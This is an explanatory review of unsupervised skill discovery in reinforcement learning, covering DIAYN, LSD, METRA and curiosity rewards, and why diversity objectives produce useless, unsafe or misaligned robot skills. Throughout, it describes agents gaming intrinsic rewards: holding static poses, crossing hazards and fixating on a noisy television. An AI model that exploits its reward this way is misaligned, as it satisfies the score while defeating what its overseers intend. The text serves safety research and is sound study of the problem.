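# Learning skills without a reward: why the results can be useless or harmful, and what human feedback can correct

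## What it means to learn skills without a reward

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent, usually a simulated robot, learns a range of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. With no outside score to separate good behaviours from bad ones, the agent trains on a score it computes itself, which typically rises when its behaviours differ from one another. Researchers hope that these behaviours will be useful in later tasks. But a score for being different doesn't measure what people want, so the agent can learn many behaviours that are pointless or dangerous.

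### States, actions and rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning has four parts. The state describes the situation at one moment, which for a robot means its joint angles and speeds, and perhaps its position in the room. An action is what the agent does next, such as setting a target angle for each joint. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is nearly always a neural network and is usually written as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is a number that arrives after each action. Training adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, to increase the total reward in an episode (one run from start to finish), and anything the reward leaves out has no influence on the result.

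Someone has to write the reward for a task. To make a robot run, an engineer might start by rewarding forward speed, but the robot may then hop on its knees or burn out its motors, so the reward has to be corrected. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result for legged robots as a sum of many terms that trades task performance against robustness and energy use, with a coefficient to tune for each term. The robot in that paper learns without any task reward, but it still needs six hand-written penalties for bouncing, tilting, motor torque, joint acceleration, jerky commands and collisions, with weights that range from −2.0 to −0.00000025. "Without a reward" therefore means without a task reward, and the method usually still depends on some engineering judgement.

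Someone also has to design a new reward for every task, since a reward for running doesn't help an agent learn to jump. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) lists further difficulties. Some tasks give no reward until the agent reaches the goal by chance, which may never happen. Others need a person to judge each attempt. In an unfamiliar environment, it may also be unclear which tasks an agent should be able to do.

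### One policy, many skills

The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience, without a task or input from a person. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, contrasts it with an extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment and, in practice, from whoever programmed the task. The rest of the training loop can stay the same.

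To get many behaviours out of one network, researchers give the policy an extra input, a code $z$, and write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. A skill is this policy with $z$ held fixed, so each value of $z$ produces one behaviour. The repertoire is the set of all skills from one training run. The codes can come from a finite list, like the 100 codes Cui and colleagues gave their robot, or from a continuous space, in which case the repertoire has no definite size.

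Suppose the agent is a point in the middle of a walled room. The state is its two coordinates, and an action is a short step in any direction. At the start of each episode, the training program draws one of four codes at random and keeps it until the episode ends. A second network takes only the point's position as input and predicts which code was drawn. The reward is high when that network assigns the correct code a high probability.

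At first the code has no effect on the policy. The point wanders in the same way under all four codes, so the second network guesses the code correctly a quarter of the time. Then, by chance, episodes with code 1 end slightly more often in the east. Once the second network learns this, an eastward step under code 1 earns more than a westward one, so training strengthens the drift. The other three codes earn most in places where code 1 does not go. After enough episodes code 1 heads east, code 2 north, code 3 west and code 4 south. Nobody specified these directions, and a different random start could produce the diagonals instead. Eysenbach and colleagues ran this experiment with six codes, and the six skills spread away from the centre of the box in the same way.

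Marking a patch of floor near the east wall as a hazard doesn't change the training. The reward depends only on how well the code can be inferred from the agent's position, and the marked patch is as useful for that as any other. When given code 1, the agent will run straight across the hazard.

### What people hope to gain

A downstream task is one that the agent receives after learning its skills, and it has its own reward. There are three common ways to use the skills on such a task. The easiest is to try them and keep whichever scores best. Another is to continue training that skill on the task's reward, which is called fine-tuning. The third is to freeze the skills and train a small controller that only chooses which skill to run next. In the navigation test of Eysenbach and colleagues, a four-legged robot had to visit five waypoints in a fixed order, with a reward only on reaching each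 one. A controller that picked a new skill every 100 steps learned to do this, while standard methods that chose raw motor commands did poorly.

In the same paper, fine-tuning a learned skill reached good scores faster than starting from a random network on all three robots tested. The comparison excludes the steps spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice without a reward needn't be counted or that many tasks will benefit from it. That is reasonable for a simulator, but with a single task and a real robot, the steps saved by fine-tuning might not make up for those spent on practice.

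Laskin and colleagues built a standard test of whether practice without a reward helps an agent learn later tasks. The agent practises for up to two million steps with no task reward, then has 100,000 steps on each of twelve downstream tasks, which involve a walking biped, a quadruped or a robot arm. They tested eight leading methods in 2021, and all made progress but none solved the benchmark.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied reward-free training to a real humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. After training, the user supplies a goal, a motion to follow or a reward. The system translates it into a code, and the policy performs the task without retraining. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the approach to handling objects, so a reward supplied after training can produce carrying, pushing or kicking. Its training also uses two collections of unlabelled motion recordings, so the agent no longer learns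 from its own experience alone.

Skills that look varied in training can also fail on reuse simply because the agent starts a few metres away. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, took an agent that had always started its training episodes at the same spot and moved the starting point. The same skill code then produced a different path, because the policy had tied its movements to absolute position. A skill such as walking forward should not depend on where in the room it begins.

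### Useless, unsafe and misaligned

Three faults can spoil a repertoire, and they call for different remedies.

A useless skill serves no later task. The standard example is a robot that stands still in a slightly different pose for each code. A network can tell the codes apart perfectly from the joint angles, but a person watching sees the same motionless robot. Cui and colleagues measured this on a simulated Unitree A1, a dog-sized quadruped. They trained one version in which the guessing network received everything about the body's motion, including joint angles, and another in which it received only the body's linear and angular velocity. The first version's reward rose fastest of all the versions they tried, yet in most of its skills the robot stood still. They then ran each skill for 20 seconds and measured how much of the range of velocities and tilts each version's skills reached.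 The first version covered 22.2%, while the velocity-only version covered 42.9%. A rising intrinsic reward is therefore poor evidence that a robot is learning useful skills.

An unsafe skill damages the agent, people or surroundings, or enters a forbidden area. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, picture a cooking robot that practises diverse things to do with a kitchen knife. Harming a person with it is, by the measure of diversity, one more distinct thing to do. (This is an illustration, and no one ran it as an experiment.)

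A misaligned skill achieves something in a way people would not want. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) illustrates this with a drawing of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. The glass arrives, so a check on the outcome alone would pass this skill. The problem is how the humanoid moves between the start and the finish, so finding it requires looking at the whole movement.

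Whether a movement has any of these faults depends on what the people in charge want from the robot, which can't be read from its joint angles. Eysenbach and colleagues reported flips among the varied behaviours that their simulated runner had learned without any reward. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, treat flipping by the same runner as potentially damaging and train the agent to avoid it. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, show a backflip among the relevant skills that their method found. Each treatment of flipping is sensible for its own purpose.

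### The claim under examination

In 2023 Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana wrote that because this kind of learning is unconstrained, it often results in "the accumulation of several unusable, unsafe or misaligned skills". They attributed this to the agent's lack of context about the world. The agent treats every part of the environment as equally relevant and ties its skills to whatever it can change, whether or not that is important or safe. They concluded that people must be brought into the training process.

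The argument makes two claims. The first is empirical, that an agent trained on the objective alone will often learn bad skills. "Often" leaves open how many, and the answer surely varies with the robot, the room and the objective. The second claim, that human feedback is the remedy, does not follow from the first, because one could instead restrict training to features chosen in advance, show the agent expert demonstrations, or write down the forbidden areas. The 2023 paper argues that an agent can still learn undesirable skills within a well-chosen feature, and that demonstrations are too expensive to collect in quantity. Its 2025 successor adds that rules fixed in advance cover only the dangers their writer thought of, whereas an agent in training may discover new ones. This last argument seems the strongest of the three, because it gives people a reason to watch the training as well as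 prepare for it. It is also the hardest to test, because of how the experiments get their "human" answers.

### Test worlds and simulated annotators

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated worlds.

- **The 2D room.** A point moves inside walls and senses only its two coordinates. In the 2025 version the room is circular, has four fixed hazardous areas, and gives the agent 75 steps from the centre.
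- **Half-Cheetah.** A flat, two-legged runner moves forwards or backwards along a line. Typical skills are running at various speeds, flipping and falling over.
- **Ant.** A four-legged body walks freely over a plane. Its state has 111 numbers in the version that Eysenbach and colleagues used, so there is far more room for skills that differ without mattering.
- **Safety Gymnasium.** A collection of robots, from a simple point to an ant, moves through rooms with hazards or objects. In one room the agent has to avoid four danger zones, and in another it has a box to push.

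In nearly all of these studies a simulated annotator gives the human feedback. This is a program that answers in a person's place from a reward or rule that the experimenters wrote. In the 2025 study of the 2D room, the imagined person prefers paths that travel as far as possible from the start while avoiding the unsafe regions. The program replaces that sentence with a formula:

$$r_t = \lVert p_t - p_0 \rVert + \lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert - \mathbb{1}[p_t \in \text{hazardous area}]$$

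Here $p_t$ is the agent's position at step $t$. The first term is the distance from the start, the second is the length of the latest step, and the last subtracts one whenever the agent is in a hazard. Given two short stretches of behaviour, the program picks the one that scores higher under this formula. The agent receives only these choices, not the formula.

Other annotators apply rules instead of comparing. Luan and colleagues built one that labels a stretch of behaviour, typically 20 states long, as bad if any state is undesirable, good if every state is desirable, and neutral otherwise. They made the rule strict deliberately, arguing that people who care about safety dislike even a brief step into a hazard.

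In the 2026 paper, Hussonnois and colleagues say that such programs make experiments easier to run and reproduce. The time people would need instead can be estimated from their earlier paper, for which they made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour, looking at still pictures of paths. At that pace, a person would need two hours for a single training run in Safety Gymnasium, where the settings call for 280 comparisons in each of ten sessions. Testing one method in one room, with five repetitions for each of five robots, would take fifty hours.

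Somebody still has to write a reward, and the English sentence does not settle what it should be. The 2025 paper uses almost the same sentence for the 2D room and for the hazard room in Safety Gymnasium, where it adds a clause about staying inside the walls. Yet the penalty for a step in an unsafe region is 1 in the 2D room and 100 in the hazard room. Both are possible readings of "avoid unsafe regions", and a real person might hold either or waver between them. A good result with a simulated annotator shows that training can recover a rule somebody already knew how to write, but the reason to have people watch is to catch dangers that nobody had written down.

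## Choosing a diversity objective and knowing what it ignores

Someone has to choose the intrinsic reward that produces a robot's skills before people can judge them. Most current methods use one of two kinds. Mutual-information objectives reward a skill for visiting states from which an observer could tell which skill code the agent is following. Distance-maximising objectives reward a skill for travelling far in a direction of its own. The choice between them strongly affects how many skills merely hold a pose, but it has much less effect on safety because neither objective accounts for harm.

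### Mutual information and the DIAYN reward

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $S$ be the state of the agent at a random moment and $Z$ the code it is following. Then

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain and $\log N$ when $N$ outcomes are equally likely (with natural logarithms throughout). The first form is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second form is large when the skills together visit many states but each skill keeps to a few predictable ones. The two forms always have the same value, but they lead to different algorithms. The first requires a network that predicts codes from states, and the second requires some way to estimate how widely the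 states spread.

Eysenbach and colleagues built their 2018 method, known as DIAYN after the initials of the paper's title, on the first form. Their program draws every code with the same fixed probability $p(z)$, so $H(Z)$ never changes and only $H(Z \mid S)$ is left to reduce. Written as an average over codes and the states they lead to, the mutual information is

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

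The term $p(z \mid s)$ is the true probability that code $z$ was active, given that the agent is in state $s$. Computing it exactly would mean summing over everything that every skill might do. DIAYN therefore trains a network to estimate it, called the discriminator and written $q(z \mid s)$. This is the guessing network from the four-code example of the walled room. Putting $q$ in place of $p$ can only lower the average, because the difference between the two versions is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between probability distributions that is never negative. So

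$$I(S;Z) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

and the expression in brackets becomes the reward at each step:

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Training the discriminator brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the policy raises the bound. Both networks maximize the same quantity, so the method avoids many of the instabilities that arise when two networks compete.

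The second term is a constant, but it is needed because $\log q$ is never above zero. Without it, an agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. With it, a discriminator that does better than chance gives a reward of zero or more, so the agent gains by staying alive. Eysenbach and colleagues also consider the case where every skill eventually reaches a state in which all the sensors are broken. The discriminator can then only guess, and the reward is exactly zero. But if only one skill breaks its sensors, the broken readings identify its code perfectly, and that skill earns the maximum reward.

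### Why standing still can earn the maximum

With four equally likely codes, $p(z)$ is 1/4 and $-\log p(z)$ is $\log 4$, about 1.386. Since $\log q$ cannot exceed zero, the reward for each step is at most 1.386. The reward is 1.281 when the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 0.9, 0.693 when it gives 0.5, and zero when it guesses blindly at 0.25. The total reward over a 200-step episode is at most about 277.

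Suppose a four-legged robot runs north, east, south or west according to its code. Once the four paths have separated, the discriminator can identify the code with certainty, and every step earns 1.386. Now suppose the robot stays in place and bends one knee to 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. The discriminator can identify the code from the knee angle, so every step again earns 1.386. The knee angles may earn slightly more over the episode, because the robot can reach them almost at once, while the running paths all start from the same spot and take a while to separate. The knee angles are also much easier to learn, since holding a knee still doesn't require balance.

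This follows from a general property of mutual information. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that it stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, meaning one that loses no information. The reason is visible in another way of writing it:

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s,z)}{p(s)\,p(z)}\right]$$

If someone shrinks every movement a thousandfold, the probability densities $p(s,z)$ and $p(s)$ both change by the same factor, and the factor cancels. A repertoire that spans a sports field and a repertoire that spans a coin therefore have the same mutual information, as long as an ideal observer could still tell the codes apart. The objective has infinitely many equally good solutions, and training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to reach. (A real discriminator has limited precision, so differences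 can't shrink for ever, but a few degrees at the knee are easily enough.)

Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that a slight difference between states can make skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. To counter it, they added a bonus for acting at random, $H(A \mid S, Z)$, with a weight of 0.1. To remain recognisable, a skill that acts randomly must keep well away from the others, or its random moves will carry it into the states they visit.

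On a grid of squares, the bonus spreads the skills out. The paper proves that two skills that each wander evenly over half the grid achieve the highest possible mutual information, $\log 2$. Two skills that each stay in a different corner, pushing against the wall, achieve the same value, so mutual information alone doesn't favour wandering. The bonus does, because a random action on a grid usually moves the agent to another square. On a legged robot, random motor commands mostly produce trembling, so there is less reason to expect the bonus to make the robot go anywhere.

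Park and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by measuring the distance between the first and last states of an episode. On both Half-Cheetah and Ant, skills learned with DIAYN ended closer to their starting states than a random policy did. So did skills learned with DADS, which uses the second form of mutual information and predicts the next state from the code. In a further test, a controller had to use the learned skills to get Half-Cheetah over a row of hurdles. Its score fell as DIAYN and DADS training increased from 500,000 episodes to two million, even though the extra training made the skills easier to identify.

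These results contrast with the running and walking that Eysenbach and colleagues had reported for the same two robots, but the settings differed. For example, Park and colleagues gave Ant continuous codes, while the 2018 experiments used a finite list. The objective therefore strongly tends to produce static skills, but does not necessarily do so in every implementation.

A common fix is to give the discriminator only the robot's position on the floor, so that the robot gets no diversity reward for bending a knee. But someone has to choose those coordinates, and the robot then has no incentive to learn skills it performs in place, such as turning or crouching.

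### Paying for distance

Park and colleagues found a way to reward movement without choosing the coordinates. Let $\phi$ be a network that maps each state to a point in a small learned space with as many dimensions as the code. Suppose the discriminator guesses the code from the displacement in that space between the start of an episode, $s_0$, and its end, $s_T$. Up to a constant, the mutual-information score then splits in two:

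$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - (\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)) \rVert^2 = (\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0) \rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

The first term on the right is large when the displacement points in the direction of $z$. The second term is a penalty on long displacements. Their method, LSD, drops the penalty and keeps the first term, which it pays out step by step:

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

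where $s'$ is the state after $s$. On its own this reward would be easy to cheat. The network $\phi$ could stretch its space without limit, and a robot that barely moved would appear to travel for miles. LSD therefore adds a constraint, $\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(y) \rVert \leq \lVert x-y \rVert$, so that two points in the learned space can never be further apart than the states they stand for. A large reward now requires a large change of state.

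In a flat room, $\phi$ could be the agent's position. With a code that points east, a one-metre step east earns a reward of 1, a step north earns 0 and a step west earns −1, so running 20 metres east earns 20. Bending a knee by 40 degrees (0.7 radians) earns at most 0.7 in total. Holding the knee there earns nothing more, whereas DIAYN would keep giving a reward of 1.386 per step.

A drawback of LSD is that, unlike a mutual-information objective, it depends on the units of measurement. A robot that measured its knee angles in degrees instead of radians would earn much more reward for bending its knees. Park and colleagues rescale each sensor reading by how much it varied over 10,000 runs of a random policy, but they acknowledge that the shape of the reachable region in those rescaled units still affects what the robot learns.

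On Ant, LSD produced skills that travelled far from the start in almost every direction, while most other methods learned only poses unless they had help with the choice of coordinates. After training, the agent can also use the learned space to reach a goal, by picking the code that points from its current position in that space to the goal's position. Park and colleagues tested this with a simple point agent that had trained only in 10-step episodes starting within 10 units of the centre. With goals up to 80 units from the centre along each axis, it succeeded 92% of the time. DIAYN with the same range of starting points succeeded 5% of the time, and a version restricted to position coordinates 15%.

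An objective that favours distance can still produce useless skills. When Park and colleagues trained Ant with 16 discrete codes, they counted five skills that travelled, six that rotated, three that posed and two that flipped the robot over. With continuous codes, the skills were less varied and mostly moved the robot as far as possible in different directions.

Measuring distance between sensor readings breaks down when the agent sees through a camera, because two images can differ in thousands of pixels while the robot has hardly moved. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced it with temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. The constraint becomes

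$$\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s') \rVert \leq 1 \quad \text{for any two states one step apart}$$

If each step covers at most one unit, a journey of $k$ steps covers at most $k$, so the local rule limits distances everywhere.

METRA derives the same reward from a different starting point, the formula for mutual information, in which it replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance. The divergence compares only the probabilities of outcomes. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it also depends on how far apart the skills are. After several simplifications, one of which considers only the last state of each episode, the reward is again $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$. The paper reports that METRA was the first method of this kind to discover varied walking and running from camera images on a simulated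 quadruped and humanoid.

They also observe that the choice of distance determines which behaviours an agent prioritises, since a small code can represent only a few directions. With temporal distance, the agent prioritises places that take a long time to reach. A knee pose ranks low because it is only a few time steps from any other pose, while a place across the room ranks high whether it is safe, like a doorway, or dangerous, like a fire.

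### A hazard on the way costs nothing

When the rewards for a whole episode are added up, every intermediate point $\phi(s_t)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z = (\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z$$

The total reward depends only on where the episode starts and ends, so two paths between the same points receive the same total, even if one goes through a fire.

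In practice episodes have a fixed length, which makes things worse. For example, an agent on a floor of square tiles might move one tile north, east, south or west at each step, with $\phi$ as its position. The code points east, and the episode lasts ten steps. A hazard covers the third to sixth tiles to the east and extends one tile to either side of the agent's straight path. If the agent goes straight, it earns 10 and spends four steps in the hazard. To go round, it must take two steps north, which earn nothing, so it has eight steps left to go east and earns 8. Training on this reward will therefore teach the agent to go straight through the hazard.

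Training programs usually discount later rewards slightly, so the sum no longer cancels exactly, but this makes little difference here. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the straight path earns about 9.56 and the best detour about 7.61.

Some hazards do affect the total, because they interfere with movement. If the agent falls into a pit and the episode ends, it loses the distance it would have covered afterwards. A wall lengthens the journey to whatever lies behind it, and temporal distance includes that detour. But wet paint, a sleeping cat or a fragile vase may not slow the agent down, in which case it earns the same reward for walking over them as for walking over bare floor.

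In the tile example, a little information would change the outcome. Luan and colleagues multiply each step's reward by a weight $w(s)$, derived from human labels, that is small in places people have marked as bad. With a weight of 0 in the hazard and 1 elsewhere, the straight path loses the reward for the four steps that begin on hazardous tiles and earns 6. The detour still earns 8, which is now the higher total. The intermediate points no longer cancel because the weights differ from place to place.

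DIAYN's reward does not cancel either, because it scores each state separately. But as with the marked patch in the walled room, a hazardous tile that identifies the code earns the agent as much reward as any other tile that does.

### What theory guarantees about such skills

A repertoire with the highest possible mutual information can be good preparation in an exact sense, even if individual skills look pointless. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved this under narrow conditions in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*.

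A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps given more weight. With three states, the shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so they place the policy at a point in a triangle. The points that policies can reach form a shape with flat sides and corners. If a task's reward depends only on the state, a policy's score is a weighted sum of its shares, and some corner always achieves the highest score. Every corner also represents a policy that is best for some reward.

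Mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's point and the average point of the whole repertoire. Maximising it gives probability only to the skills furthest from the average. These lie at corners, so every skill in an optimal repertoire is the best possible policy for some reward. This doesn't guarantee that the skill is useful, because the reward could be one that nobody would ever write, such as a reward for standing in a fire.

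The proof also shows that, except in unusually symmetrical cases, there cannot be more distinct skills than states. There can be far more corners, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there could be as many as 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 distinct skills, and adding more codes would only produce duplicates. A user who tries every skill and keeps the best will therefore get a suboptimal result on many tasks.

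What is optimal is the average of the repertoire, taken as a starting point for further learning. For a starting distribution $\rho$ and a reward $r$, the theorem defines the cost of adapting as

$$\min_{\rho^*} \left[\, \text{regret}(\rho^*, r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\Vert\, \rho) \,\right]$$

Regret is the reward lost compared with the best possible policy, and the second term measures how far the adapted distribution $\rho^*$ has moved from the starting distribution. An opponent then picks the reward that maximizes this cost. The starting distribution with the lowest worst-case cost is the average state distribution of the skills with maximum mutual information, and that cost equals the mutual information.

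Suppose an agent can go to any of three rooms and stay there, ignoring travel time. The optimal repertoire has one skill per room, so on average the agent spends a third of its time in each. Whichever room the opponent chooses to reward, the penalty for adapting is at most $\log 3$, about 1.10. Now suppose the third room is on fire, and everyone agrees that no task will ever require being there. If the agent instead started with a policy that divided its time equally between the other two rooms, the penalty would be at most $\log 2$, about 0.69. Preparing for every reward makes the penalty larger because the agent also practises staying in the burning room, which nobody wants it to do.

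The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. It requires a finite number of states, separate parameters for each skill, and networks that make no errors. It also treats adaptation as a single exact step in the space of state distributions. No practical algorithm can take that step, because it would have to know how every change to the policy alters the states the policy visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic. The theorem also applies only to mutual information, so it does not cover LSD or METRA.

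### The 2021 benchmark and the methods since

Because the theory is so idealised, the case for these objectives depends mainly on experiments. The URLB benchmark (Laskin et al., 2021) compared three groups of methods. Knowledge-based methods reward the agent for encountering events it fails to predict, a form of curiosity. Data-based methods reward it for collecting varied states. Competence-based methods, which included DIAYN and the related APS and SMM, learn skills that are each selected by a code.

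The skill-learning group did much worse than the other two. In *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control*, Laskin (2022) called this result surprising and attributed it to the discriminator. He argued that the number of varied examples a discriminator needs to classify behaviours accurately grows exponentially, so it works only where few behaviours are possible.

Laskin illustrated the point with two versions of a one-legged hopper. In the version from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, the episode ends when the hopper loses its balance. In the DeepMind Control Suite version, the episode continues while the hopper lies on the ground. He trained one agent with DIAYN, one with a curiosity method and one with a reward of +1 for every step, then measured how well each hopped. In Gym, the DIAYN and +1 agents hopped better than the curiosity agent. In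 the Control Suite, the performance of the DIAYN and +1 agents dropped sharply.

This casts doubt on some of the early successes. Eysenbach and colleagues trained their hopper in Gym, where a fall ends the episode. DIAYN's reward is normally zero or more, so under that rule it partly rewards staying upright, much like the +1. The person who wrote the rule had therefore already given the agent some information about good behaviour. A team that moves a method to a simulator without that rule, or to a real robot that can lie on the floor indefinitely, may not get the same skills.

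Laskin's remedy was contrastive learning. His method, CIC, trains a network to score the code that matches a movement higher than other codes, rather than to predict the code directly. CIC rewards the agent for spreading its movements widely in the space that the network learns. On the version of URLB in which the agent reads its own joint angles and speeds, CIC scored 1.78 times as high as earlier skill-learning methods and 1.19 times as high as all earlier methods.

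Laskin concluded that the problem was how earlier methods had approximated mutual information, not the goal of maximising it. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because CIC changed both how the network learns and what the agent is rewarded for. In the version he tested, the reward is an estimate of how widely the movements spread. Better approximation also doesn't answer the invariance argument, since even with a perfect discriminator the agent would be rewarded just as fully for varying its knee angles.

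Later work has partly brought the two families together. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) trains $\phi$ with a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, without METRA's Wasserstein distance or its explicit constraint. Its loss for a step from $s$ to $s'$ under code $z$ is

$$-(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z + \log \sum_{z'} e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z'}$$

The first part pulls the step towards its own code, and the second pushes it away from the other codes. The policy's reward is still $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$, which includes no penalty for passing through a hazard.

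Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, changed which codes the agent practises. METRA draws them from a fixed distribution, whether or not the agent has mastered them. Their method trains a second policy to propose codes on which the agent has recently been improving, since these probably leave more to learn. They report a 15% improvement over existing methods when agents with many sensor readings had to reach goals without further training. The reward is new as well:

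$$r = \lVert z-\phi(s) \rVert - \lVert z-\phi(s') \rVert$$

It rewards the agent for getting closer to a target point $z$. When the reward is summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in METRA's reward, leaving only the distance to the target at the start minus the distance at the end.

In 2026, Park and colleagues addressed a problem with how these methods reuse old experience. The program stores each path with the code the agent was following, but as $\phi$ changes, the same code comes to stand for a different behaviour, so the stored label becomes misleading. Their method, GenDa, relabels each old path with its direction under the current $\phi$. It learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and a simulated fish, while METRA, CIC, DIAYN and the 2024 contrastive method failed on both.

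URLB is also less challenging than it used to be. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores from camera images with an agent that learns a model of its environment. It also warns that the environment hardly changes between practice and test, which makes URLB easier for such agents.

All this progress is in how many skills an agent finds, how fast it finds them and how well they carry over to later tasks. URLB's score measures only how well the agent performs after adapting to one of twelve chosen rewards, including one for making the walking biped flip. A harmful skill therefore doesn't lower the score unless it gets in the way of the task.

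### Swapping harmful and harmless states

DIAYN, LSD, METRA and their successors use different formulas, but all of them compute rewards from states, codes and networks trained on states and codes. Let $h(s)$ be 1 if a state is harmful and 0 if it isn't. None of the formulas includes $h$. Suppose we swap the labels, replacing $h(s)$ with $1 - h(s)$, and leave the robot and its surroundings unchanged. Every repertoire keeps the same score, so the best one is still the best, even if the share of its time spent in harmful states rises from 10% to 90%.

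An objective of this kind therefore can't by itself make an agent avoid harm. When an agent avoids it, something else has connected harm with the score, such as a rule that ends the episode after a fall, a choice of which inputs the discriminator receives, or damage that slows the robot down. Such connections can also reward harm. LSD rewards large changes, and tumbling down a staircase changes a robot's position and orientation a great deal in a short time. The only way to know how often a trained agent enters hazards in a given room is to measure it.

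Adding a damage sensor to the state would not solve the problem. A mutual-information objective rewards skills for being distinguishable, and the sensor's reading is one more way to distinguish them. If a robot damages itself under one skill code and not under another, the codes become easier to tell apart, so the damage could raise the reward unless someone also specifies that damage is bad.

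## Curiosity, control and self-confidence as rewards

An agent can also reward itself for being surprised, for keeping many options open or, if it is a language model, for being confident in its answers. Researchers chose these rewards because they usually accompany something useful, such as exploring, staying in control or getting the answer right. But training raises the reward by whatever means is easiest, and an agent can earn each of these rewards without providing the benefit.

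### Curiosity and the noisy television

A curious agent trains a second network to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is high when the prediction is bad. Let $x_t$ be the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $\phi$ a network that reduces an observation to a short list of features. The reward is

$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used the squared distance between predicted and actual features as the reward. As the agent gets to know a place, its predictions improve and the reward there shrinks, which should drive it to explore elsewhere.

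They tried this in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. During training, the agent never received the game score or any signal that a game had ended. They removed the end signal because it can reveal the task, as with Laskin's hopper. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The curious agent still scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games when its features came from a network trained to identify which action had been taken.

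In Breakout the agent even avoided dying, because a new game starts with a full wall of bricks, which the agent had seen many times and could easily predict. Burda and colleagues write that death is "to be avoided only if it is boring", so if dying led somewhere new, the same reward would encourage it. They suspect that game design partly explains the high scores, because designers tend to show new things to people who play well. In a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agent did worse than a random one.

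The reward fails when the next observation stays unpredictable however much the agent learns. Suppose the agent finds a television whose remote control picks one of eight channels at random. The best possible prediction gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press earns the agent $\log 8$, about 2.08, however long it has been watching. Exploring the rest of the building earns it less and less as it learns the layout, so an agent with no other reward should end up pressing the button forever.

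Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received +1 for reaching it. With that reward alone, it never found the goal. With curiosity added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. This was a fairly mild test, because the goal reward could draw the agent away from the television, and an agent trained on curiosity alone would have no such reward.

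The oldest fix is Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random noise never becomes easier to predict, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards on a 30 × 30 grid. Each tile in one half has a fixed pattern that the agent can learn, and each tile in the other half shows 200 fresh random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average error on the learnable tiles was 7.11 when the agent was rewarded for error and 2.94 when it was rewarded for the fall in error. Guessing one half for each of 200 bits gives an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for error had apparently learned almost nothing about the learnable tiles.

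*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several other repairs, which have narrower limits. One keeps only the features that the agent's actions can affect, so that it ignores a television it can't control, but this fails if the agent can change the channel. Another counts how often the agent has visited each state, which isn't feasible when there are too many states. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) adds that a bonus can work with a television that flips among a few preset pictures and still trap the agent in front of one that keeps showing new ones. All these repairs deal with noise, and none checks whether what the agent learns to predict is harmful.

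### Empowerment and other people's options

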